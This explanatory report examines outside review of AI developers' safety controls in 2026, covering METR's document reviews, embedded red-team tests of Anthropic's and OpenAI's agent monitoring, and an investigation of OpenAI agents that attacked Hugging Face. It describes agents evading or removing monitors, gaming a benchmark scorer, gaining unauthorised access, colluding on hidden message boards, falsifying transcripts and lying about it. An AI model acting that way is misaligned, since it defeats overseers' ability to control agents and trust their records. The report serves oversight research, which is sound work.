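An outside expert can also review how a developer plans or runs its experiments, instead of the argument it bases on them. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so OpenAI cannot recall them if it discovers a danger after release. Criticism of the method can improve the evidence before a developer relies on it. In May 2026, by contrast, METR could tell Anthropic how to word its next survey, but the most reassuring answer available in the existing one was still "below 50%". The drawback is that a reviewer can approve a method without taking a view on how much risk remains.

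Expertise limits what one reviewer can cover. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. It also said it lacked the expertise to investigate deeply whether AI research was a good early indicator for such fields. The biology testers at SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Dividing a report among specialists makes sense, but it may leave no one responsible for finding a fault in a system that several chapters depend on.

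### Evidence the reviewer never sees

METR distinguishes reviewing a developer's case from building an independent one. In a document review, the developer decides which risks to discuss and supplies most of the evidence, and the reviewer starts from that material. After the 2025 pilot, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could run ten tests and report only the seven with good results, and a reviewer might criticise those seven at length without learning about the other three.

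The assurance checklist offers some protection against a company withholding evidence. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. A company that concealed such evidence would then have to make a false statement rather than just keep quiet. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, which gives them a chance to object to anything false. But this works only if an employee notices the falsehood and is willing to report it.

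For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the model's assessment was that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but this one had documents that readers of the public report did not, and without them the missing incident would have been very hard to notice.

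Honest developers also leave out problems they do not know about. Anthropic disclosed in August that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against help with biological weapons had not worked on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 vetted contractors used those platforms, which carried 133 million exchanges, and none of the affected traffic reached a monitoring system. Anthropic published its February report during that period and did not treat the platforms as a source of risk. It later searched the exchanges and found no clear malicious use, but said the failure made it more likely that other problems remained undiscovered.

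METR's May review did not cover the section of the February report that contained the fault. An expert reading that section would probably have missed it too. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, the affected traffic could be found only by going back to the raw transcripts.

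## Testing safeguards from inside the company

Embedded testers, who work inside the company, may find faults that its own staff have not noticed and so cannot disclose in a survey answer or a risk report. METR has published accounts of two such exercises, one at Anthropic in early 2026 and one at OpenAI that summer.

### From agreement to publication

Before an exercise starts, the company and the testers agree on its scope, which sets out the systems the testers will examine, the questions they will try to answer and what they may publish afterwards. In the OpenAI exercise described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the main questions were what share of agents' work the monitoring covered and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. The scope also needs a cutoff date, because the system may change during the exercise. The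 OpenAI exercise covered the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July, the day the testers started, and left out changes then in progress.

The company then has to decide how much access to give and what restrictions to impose. Both testers at OpenAI had an escort on site and used company devices that "never left the premises", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Attackers can also target an evaluator's own systems. An August 2026 notice on METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information.

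Once inside, the testers have to learn how the system works from code, documents and staff, and these sources can conflict. For example, the code might show that an older tool isn't connected to the monitor that company policy requires, while an engineer explains that a replacement is due next month.

Next, the testers check what they have learned against the live system. A tester might take the coding agent's place, use a dummy password to enter a system unrelated to the task, and wait for an alert. If nobody responds, the company's records can help the tester work out why. The session may never have reached the monitor, the monitor may have classified it as harmless, or an employee may have dismissed the alert, and each of these failures needs a different repair.

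The testers report privately to the people who can fix the problems. Engineers need exact details, which would also help an attacker, so the private report usually contains far more than the public one. The company decides what to fix. Ideally, the testers then repeat the same attacks and try some variations, since a hasty fix may block only the example in the report. Publication comes last, and METR published its account of the OpenAI exercise on 22 October, ten weeks after the testers had finished.

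### Three weeks at each company

METR (2026) published a short notice about the Anthropic exercise in March and added fuller findings in May. The two exercises were about the same length but differed in staffing and scope.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | One METR researcher | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit |
| Time | Three weeks in early 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
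| Access | Substantial access to relevant systems and information, with staff available throughout | Internal code and documents, the monitor's instructions and settings, and interviews with about a dozen staff |
| Scope | A subset of the monitoring and security systems | How much agent activity the monitoring covered, and whether agents could disable or subvert it |
| Private report | 26 pages | 61 pages |
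| Public account | Short notice, then fuller findings two months later | Brief summary |
| Repairs | Anthropic fixed some weaknesses; METR does not report testing the fixes | OpenAI says it fixed those affecting its production safeguards; the testers have not checked |

David Rein of METR did the testing at Anthropic. His task was to imagine that he was an evil version of Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting caught, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Rein found several new weaknesses in the monitoring, but METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

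A company can have weak monitoring and still face a low risk if its agents are poor at exploiting the weaknesses. Rein also expected the monitoring to catch at least some of a highly misaligned model's attacks, probably within days or weeks, although he thought the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower.

These two statements are compatible because a persistent attacker gives the monitor many chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor catches only 10% of attacks, each independently of the others. Over 20 attacks, it would have about an 88% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). The company would then know that something was wrong, but the earlier attacks might already have done damage or, as Rein warned, prepared the way for a larger attack. He thought a later investigation would probably uncover most of the earlier attacks, though not all, unless the agent had tampered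 with the monitoring first.

The monitors were also improving. For one broad type of attack, Rein reported that an AI researcher without security experience could extremely easily get past the best monitors from six months earlier. Against a monitor based on Opus 4.6, he estimated that his own attacks of this type succeeded about 20% of the time. That failure rate is still high for an important control, and some other types of attack worked much more reliably.

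Besides a list of faults, the exercise gave Anthropic recordings of agent sessions with hidden attacks in them and a small test of whether models can recognise good attack ideas. METR expected the recordings and the test to help Anthropic improve its monitoring. For instance, the company could run the recordings through each new monitor and count how many attacks it catches, without waiting for another visit.

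### The OpenAI exercise

The OpenAI testers also found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. METR's published wording suggests different degrees of certainty about them. It describes some as weaknesses found in the system and others as things that agents could do "in principle" or could "likely" do, so the testers may not have carried out every attack from beginning to end.

The testers estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent activity by models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Activity was eligible if OpenAI meant it to reach the monitor, but errors or an overloaded system could still have prevented some of it from arriving, as Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains. The estimate also leaves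 out agents on an internal research service because METR could not work out how much activity that service carried.

For the company's internal Codex agents, which write and edit code, 99.2% of activity was eligible for monitoring, but actual coverage was lower. METR estimated that one fault had probably left about 10% of this eligible activity unmonitored between May and July. If so, the monitor covered about 89% of Codex activity (0.992 × 0.9) before any other losses. The 10% figure is rough because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it properly.

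Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that OpenAI's staff had spotted this fault before the exercise and fixed it while the testers were there. The testers' estimate still matters, because a company can know that a gap exists without knowing how much activity passes through it.

The monitor had a larger gap in training. When the exercise began, it did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR heard that OpenAI had monitored some of this activity between March and June. High coverage of engineers' coding tools is little evidence of how well training is monitored.

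Some of the evidence was reassuring. According to information the testers saw, the monitor returned errors on fewer than 0.2% of requests. In the sessions that reached it, the monitor also received the full record of what the agents had seen, with a few minor exceptions.

METR called the exercise a pilot for giving outside researchers deep access, and did not intend it to give the public a full picture of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received the 61-page report, and the leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version with OpenAI's redactions. The public got a brief summary, which OpenAI also had the right to redact. METR endorsed every finding in the summary, but readers cannot judge how serious the unpublished findings are.

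The two exercises can't fairly be used to rank the companies, because the testers asked different questions about different systems, and OpenAI's agents in July were more capable than Anthropic's had been in early March. 80,000 Hours also cautions against treating Anthropic as uniquely vulnerable, since it was simply the first to invite an outsider to test its systems this way.

### A person in place of a model

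Rein, the person who played the hostile agent at Anthropic, had some advantages that a real agent would lack, such as being able to plan in private. METR says that he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. An AI agent does much of its planning in written reasoning, which a monitor may be able to read. METR concluded that the models of early 2026 would have had great difficulty doing what Rein did.

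Rein also tested the models' judgement directly. He gave them 32 ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls, 16 of which a person had judged good and 16 bad, and had them classify each one. The best model scored 59%, or about 19 out of 32. Random guessing would score at least that well nearly one time in five. A researcher who works on monitoring scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. The comparison probably favours people a little, because a person also decided the correct answers, but the gap is large.

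In another test, Rein asked Opus 4.6 to produce working attacks on the monitors. The model needed many attempts, hints and full details of the monitor's instructions. It often made severe mistakes even after he had given it an effective strategy. 80,000 Hours describes the models as "comically bad" at parts of the process. A model can retry code until it works, but one failed attack on a monitor may expose the model.

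Rein had access to information about the monitoring that agents at Anthropic usually lacked, and he said that a substantial part of his confidence in the system depended on their lacking it. He expected that misaligned agents could get away with critical attacks if they always had the whole system in view or had trained on the relevant code. A developer could therefore weaken this protection by accident if it gave its agents more of its internal code to work with.

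The human tester may also have understated the danger, because he was one person working for three weeks, while the company's many agents could try far more approaches. But every clumsy attempt would give the monitor another chance to detect them.

By October, models had improved, but *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) still described them as relatively bad at concealing their actions. Recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in company logs. Later that month, though, Constantin reported that an agent based on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor at OpenAI and then denied doing so. OpenAI found out, so the report doesn't contradict Rein, but it does mean that nobody should apply METR's judgement about the models of early 2026 to those of late 2026 without testing again.

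### Small teams and moving systems

The two exercises together took about nine weeks of testers' time, which is very little for the internal systems of two large companies. Rein's informed guess was that Anthropic's monitoring had at least 5 to 20 basic faults that agents could find and use. He is also one of the two contributors to METR's account of the OpenAI exercise, so the public evidence from both companies depends heavily on one person's skill and judgement. A tester with a different background might have found different faults. Longer visits by larger teams should help. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes one such visit, in which six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI under an agreement from November 2026.

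A narrow scope makes a short visit manageable, but it limits what anyone can conclude about the company, because getting past a monitor is only one step towards serious harm. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, both companies require two people to approve access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An agent that had escaped monitoring would still have to get past that control to steal the weights, and a test of the monitoring doesn't measure how strong that control is.

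Both companies were also changing their controls during the tests. Rein expected that security improvements already under way at Anthropic would make one of his routes to a rogue deployment unlikely. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring, and METR said that the exercise did not establish how much the expanded system covered. When METR published its summary, the findings were about OpenAI's system as it had been three months earlier. They were still good evidence of what OpenAI had relied on in July and of the kinds of mistake its engineers could make, but the system could since have become much better or acquired new faults.

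Repairs are harder to judge than the original weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of Rein's discovery, but METR and 80,000 Hours name different faults as the one repaired, and METR did not publish a full list of the weaknesses the company had fixed. OpenAI's assurance covers only weaknesses that affect its "production safeguards", so others may remain. The testers have not evaluated this assurance. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI: vulnerabilità nel sistema di monitoraggio AI*, an article from an Italian technology site, omits the limit to production safeguards and reports that the company has already eliminated the weaknesses.

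Beyond individual repairs, the testers also recommended that OpenAI monitor agents at regular intervals, confirm that the monitoring takes place, test it periodically for new weaknesses and separate agents more strictly from the monitor. If OpenAI kept records of those checks, a later reviewer could examine how the monitoring had operated over several months. That would be closer to an auditor's test of operation than a three-week visit is, and it would make a silent failure easier to notice.

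At OpenAI, the testers found a weakness that agents could have used to delay monitoring indefinitely. Even with deep access, the testers could not check whether any agent had ever done so.

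## Investigations after an AI agent has caused an incident

An investigation after an incident starts from something an agent has already done. In a planned test, the testers choose what to try, and some of the company's staff know about the test. Nobody chooses when or how an incident happens, so it shows how the safety controls work as the company normally runs them. It may also expose a weakness that no tester would have thought to check.

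An incident can show that a particular failure is possible when other evidence leaves that uncertain. If a coding agent has entered an unrelated system with a password it came across, and nobody stopped it, a reviewer knows that this can happen. But a single incident doesn't show how often the controls fail or how many similar attempts they have stopped.

The main public example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into programs through specified weaknesses. OpenAI said the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". The company was measuring the agents' hacking ability and had not planned to test its own containment, so the incident is evidence of how that containment failed outside a planned test.

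### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in their data. METR published the results on 26 August, the day OpenAI published its own report. The outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

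The investigators worked mainly from two sets of records supplied by OpenAI: more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the team use its models free of charge for the analysis, which would otherwise have cost about $400,000.

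OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found the message board, which one agent had set up on an internal service for installing software. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

### What the agents wanted

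METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark.

An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break into by the method the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours the group could produce the correct answer to any task without doing the work. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and assumed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to get round this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already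 had.

The evidence on the agents' motives isn't firm. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labelled their reasons for joining. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The early accounts may therefore have been more incomplete than wrong.

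The transcripts show more clearly whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. METR describes one agent that refused to take part. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried, so OpenAI could not have counted on these agents to report one another.

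### Warnings before the attack

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation, but METR's timeline contains several facts about oversight. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to the internal software service, which agents were already using to leave each other messages. On 4 July, agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations and worked on closing the weakness. On 6 July, it switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages, and the next day it allowed experiments to restart.

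By the end of 8 July, agents had set up two new message boards. By 13 July, they had regained administrator access. OpenAI had treated the outage as a fault in one service. Its repair did not address the impossible tasks that gave agents a reason to cheat or the shared service that let them find each other.

The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. The agents had written openly about their plans, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had led readers to expect, but such evidence is of little use if the company recognises it only after the damage is done.

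Problems also continued after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another internal model found security material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. An investigation that stops when the attack ends can miss such material.

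OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* addresses why the safeguards failed. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims. The public explanation of why oversight failed therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which was responsible for that oversight, with support from advisers it chose.

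### METR's proposal for investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had set out what a fuller investigation would involve. It wanted developers to record incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions before the Hugging Face attack, in 44 incidents documented in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

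Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for such investigations because reporting is voluntary and the reports usually leave out the agent's written reasoning, which may be the best evidence of why it acted as it did. The Decoder's account of the proposal shows that METR wanted much more than it got at OpenAI.

| Subject | METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
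| Events | Which models took part, how their reasoning developed, and whether they colluded or deceived people | Covered |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active | Effectiveness out of scope |
| Severity | Whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
| Causes | Whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether planned fixes would address the causes | Out of scope |
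| Models | Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR also wanted investigators to be able to search training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents had happened during training. For a deeper investigation, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such an experiment could show that a particular kind of training caused the misconduct, whereas transcripts can only suggest it.

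The investigators did not have access to the main research model, so they could not try even simple experiments, such as giving it a similar task that could be solved to see whether it still cheated. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted its own researchers' access. That is an understandable way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevents outsiders from testing explanations of what the model did. A developer could keep the model out of ordinary use and still let investigators run it in a secure setting.

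METR suggested that narrower early investigations could give the public and other parties the basic facts while longer work continues. Its report on Hugging Face is one such early investigation. METR's president, Chris Painter, then raised the subject in written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. Anthropic has reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, but by 5 November METR had not published a comparable investigation of them.

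### The incidents that people notice

Investigators can only examine incidents that someone has noticed. OpenAI looked into its internal service in early July because agents had overloaded it, and the later attack hit another company, which had its own security staff. An agent that quietly misused one password might never attract attention. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. A list of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, and it probably contains too many cases that were easy to notice and too few in which the agent was careful.

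In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. It could be the last if later agents hide their actions better, so that fewer incidents come to light even if more take place.

Selection also affects the numbers within a single case. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack joined in. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the roughly 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. METR's analysis included only agents that had used the message board, so it cannot show whether the others would have behaved differently if they had found the board.

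Knowing what happened can narrow an investigation further. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the break-in. Searching this way helps find more examples of what the searchers already suspect but is likely to miss other problems.

The investigators checked the selection of transcripts by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search, and estimated from a larger sample that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, including some from the first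 set. The investigators then traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to a likely author.

During that visit they also found that agents had falsified some of the transcripts, and that an earlier scan for deception had missed this. If they had stopped after two visits, they would have based their report of the attack on less than a third of the relevant activity and treated the transcripts as more reliable than they were.

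### Records that agents can alter

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made the record show a command or result that differed from the real one. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, and their reasoning contained very little about deceiving people, but the false entries could still mislead anyone who relied on the transcripts.

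METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful falsifications. It thought this unlikely because it found no attempts of intermediate quality, and it would have expected to see some. Agents also had to take visible steps in their transcripts before they could falsify later entries, which was also reassuring. These are good reasons to trust the records of agents that developed their methods on a shared message board, but they would be weaker for an agent that already had a working method and did not need to practise.

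The investigators' records were incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a reset of its computing environment had erased it, and some ended early. Agents had also sent some messages by other routes. Agents may have deleted or changed messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained access that would probably have let them do so. The investigators saw agents try to alter messages and fail, but had no transcripts from those last days.

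Comparing records kept by different organisations offers some protection against falsified records. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, The Decoder reports. Hugging Face also said that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches OpenAI's transcripts. To hide an attack completely, an agent would have to falsify both companies' records, though in this case the agents had broken into both companies' systems.

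In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, that seems to require storing logs where the agents cannot change them.

Investigators also have to analyze the records. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart.

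The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, the model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators checked what they could by hand. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model might have caught more errors and would have reduced the risk of a model covering for its own copies.

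### The dispute over independence

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main research model.

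In online discussions, some readers objected that these terms made the report less than independent. One argued that no other industry would call it independent, since OpenAI could edit the text and decide whether to invite the same people back. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another reader objected mainly to the small team and narrow scope.

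The investigators had already disclosed part of the problem in a footnote. They wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they still stood by their substantive claims. They also stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

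The footnote is an unusually frank admission that the wish to keep developers cooperative affected the text. But the report contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied the extra transcripts that revealed the false entries. The report also quotes far more of the agents' reasoning than OpenAI's account, which contains essentially none, according to the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*.

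The scope probably limited the report more than the editing did. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreement excluded the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and the planned fixes. OpenAI could cut a finding only after it had been made, but the scope kept the investigators from examining why the safety controls had failed.

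## How much more inside testing shows than answers to questions

In 2026, reviewers assessed two developers' safety controls both by reviewing the companies' own accounts and by testing from inside. Early in the year, METR reviewed Anthropic's written argument about Claude Opus 4.6, and a METR researcher tested the company's monitoring. OpenAI described its monitoring to METR in February and March, and two testers examined it in July and August. Both tests found weaknesses that METR called novel.

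### Anthropic on paper and from inside

METR published the paper review on 12 March and a notice of the inside test on 26 March. The two reviews overlap because Anthropic's report describes many of the systems that David Rein of METR tested.

On paper, METR found little wrong with the safeguards. It agreed with Anthropic, without significant objection, that persistent rogue deployments inside the company added little to the risk of catastrophe. It listed only one minor disagreement about the safeguards: a message that turned one agent against its instructions might also influence the AI model monitoring that agent. METR's main objections were about Anthropic's tests of the model's goals and its evidence about the model's abilities.

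Working inside the company, Rein concluded that agents were sometimes in a position to start a small rogue deployment if they had information about the monitoring that they usually lacked. METR nevertheless said that none of the new weaknesses severely undermined the report's major claims.

These judgements are compatible, because a small rogue deployment that staff could easily shut down is far from a catastrophe. But although METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, the test changed the reasons for believing it. Anthropic had argued that the model's limited abilities and the safeguards around it together made ambitious harm very difficult. After the test, the argument depends more on the model's limited abilities, and each new model is likely to be less limited.

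In the paper review, METR also rated the information sufficient for every claim it graded on that point. The rating meant that Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and left no ambiguity it could easily have cleared up. A report can meet that standard and still omit a fault that nobody has found.

The paper review covered much more ground, considering eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, while Rein tested part of the monitoring and security. By asking questions, METR also learned of a different kind of coverage failure. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for any that rewarded seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those environments by hand, which made METR much less worried. METR could learn about this failure by asking because someone at Anthropic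 already knew about it.

### OpenAI's coverage figures

The summer exercise that Rein and Kaufman describe gave METR direct evidence of weaknesses in a second company's monitoring, which OpenAI's own description could not have provided.

The closest numerical comparison is on monitoring coverage. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said in March that its monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic. The testers' later figures imply that very roughly 11% of internal Codex activity went unmonitored between May and July, mostly because of one fault. That is about 100 times the share OpenAI gave in March.

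OpenAI's March statement may still have been correct. The testers' estimate starts in May, so the fault could have appeared or grown after that statement. OpenAI may also have counted only the activity it meant to monitor, or defined coding-agent traffic differently. Even so, 0.8% of Codex activity was not eligible for monitoring in July, eight times the March limit.

A reader in June who relied on the March figure would have believed that the monitor missed almost nothing. It makes little difference to an outside reader whether the figure was wrong or just old, because they have no way to tell.

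This example favors inside testing less than it seems to, because OpenAI's staff already knew about the fault, as Constantin reported. A reviewer who asked in July for a list of every known gap in coverage might have learned about it without inside testing. The testers added an estimate of its size and could also look for faults that nobody had listed.

Some of what the testers reported also came from answers to questions, such as their statement that OpenAI had monitored some training runs in the spring. They would have understood much less of the code without interviewing staff. Inside testing therefore involves asking many questions, but the testers can check many of the answers themselves.

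### The speed of research

METR's work on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a looser comparison because it concerns the size of a risk, not a safety control. In May, METR could criticise Anthropic's argument but had little evidence for measuring the acceleration. By November, after weeks with internal data, it could estimate the rate of improvement at about double.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both study the question professionally. A recent system card had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and including newer unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. Much of the difference came from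 models that outsiders could not see, and better questions about the public models would not have revealed it.

### Why these are not controlled comparisons

At Anthropic, METR reviewed on paper a whole argument about one model, in a version that Anthropic revised on 3 March. Rein tested some of the systems around the company's agents. METR did both, so the reviewers and the tester may have influenced each other. At OpenAI, the test started about four months after METR's assessment window ended. By then the company had more capable agents and was expanding its monitoring. METR had also assessed risk across the whole company, while the summer testers examined only its monitoring.

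The number of faults found is also a poor measure of either method. Rein's job was to find ways past the monitoring, so he would report more faults than someone reviewing a written argument. Both companies had agreed to let testers in, and developers that refuse may have worse controls or may be more worried about protecting secrets.

A fairer experiment would have two teams review the same system in the same month, one by questionnaire and the other by testing from inside. Neither would see the other's findings until both had submitted a list of gaps. Repeating this at several companies would show how many serious gaps the questionnaire team missed, and whether it found any that the inside team missed. METR's published exercises do not include such an experiment, so the three calculations below use invented numbers. The calculations show how the advantage of inside testing depends on facts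 that a reviewer would have to find out.

### One wrong figure in a chain of three

Suppose a company reports that its monitor covers 98% of agent activity and flags 85% of the harmful actions it sees, and that staff respond to 90% of those flags in time. The share of harmful actions that the company stops is coverage × detection × timely response:

0.98 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.75

Inside testers then discover that the true coverage is 70%. The other two figures are correct, so the calculation becomes:

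0.70 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.54

The share of harmful actions that get through has risen from 25% to 46%, although the monitor and the staff are exactly as good as the company said. Smaller errors in all three figures can have about the same effect. If the true figures are each a tenth lower than reported (88%, 77% and 81%), about 45% of harmful actions get through.

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result only when each rate is measured on the harmful actions that reached that step. The detection rate must be for harmful actions that the monitor covers, and the response rate for harmful actions that it flags. Companies will rarely have these figures. They are more likely to measure coverage over all activity, detection on planted attacks, and response times on everyday alerts, most of which are false alarms.

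This matters most if harmful actions are concentrated in activity the monitor does not cover. Suppose the monitor covers 98% of all activity, but half of the harmful actions happen in the remaining 2%. The company then stops only about 38% of them (0.50 × 0.85 × 0.90), even though every figure it reported is true. Detection and response can also fail together. If an action looks almost normal, the monitor is less likely to flag it, and an employee who sees the flag is more likely to dismiss it.

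The calculation can also be too pessimistic. It leaves out other safety controls, such as restricted permissions, which might stop an action that the monitor never sees. It treats each action separately, even though an agent that keeps trying gives the company more chances to notice it.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a control has a serious gap. If there is a gap, the company's questionnaire answers still show no problem 90% of the time, because staff don't know about the gap or don't mention it. If there is no gap, the answers show no problem 98% of the time, and in the other 2% a confused answer wrongly suggests one. An inside test misses a real gap 30% of the time and never reports one that isn't there.

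The effect is easiest to see with 1,000 such controls, of which 300 have a serious gap and 700 do not.

| Method | Clean results among the 300 with a gap | Clean results among the 700 without | Chance of a gap after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 270 | 686 | 270 / 956 = 28% |
| Inside test | 90 | 700 | 90 / 790 = 11% |

The clean questionnaire lowers the chance of a gap only from 30% to 28%, because companies with a gap and companies without one nearly always give the same answer. The clean inside test lowers the chance by almost two thirds.

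A questionnaire is far more useful when the company admits a problem. In this example, 44 questionnaires include such an admission, and 30 of them come from companies with a real gap, so the chance of a gap rises from 30% to 68%. The reviewer would then know where to send testers first.

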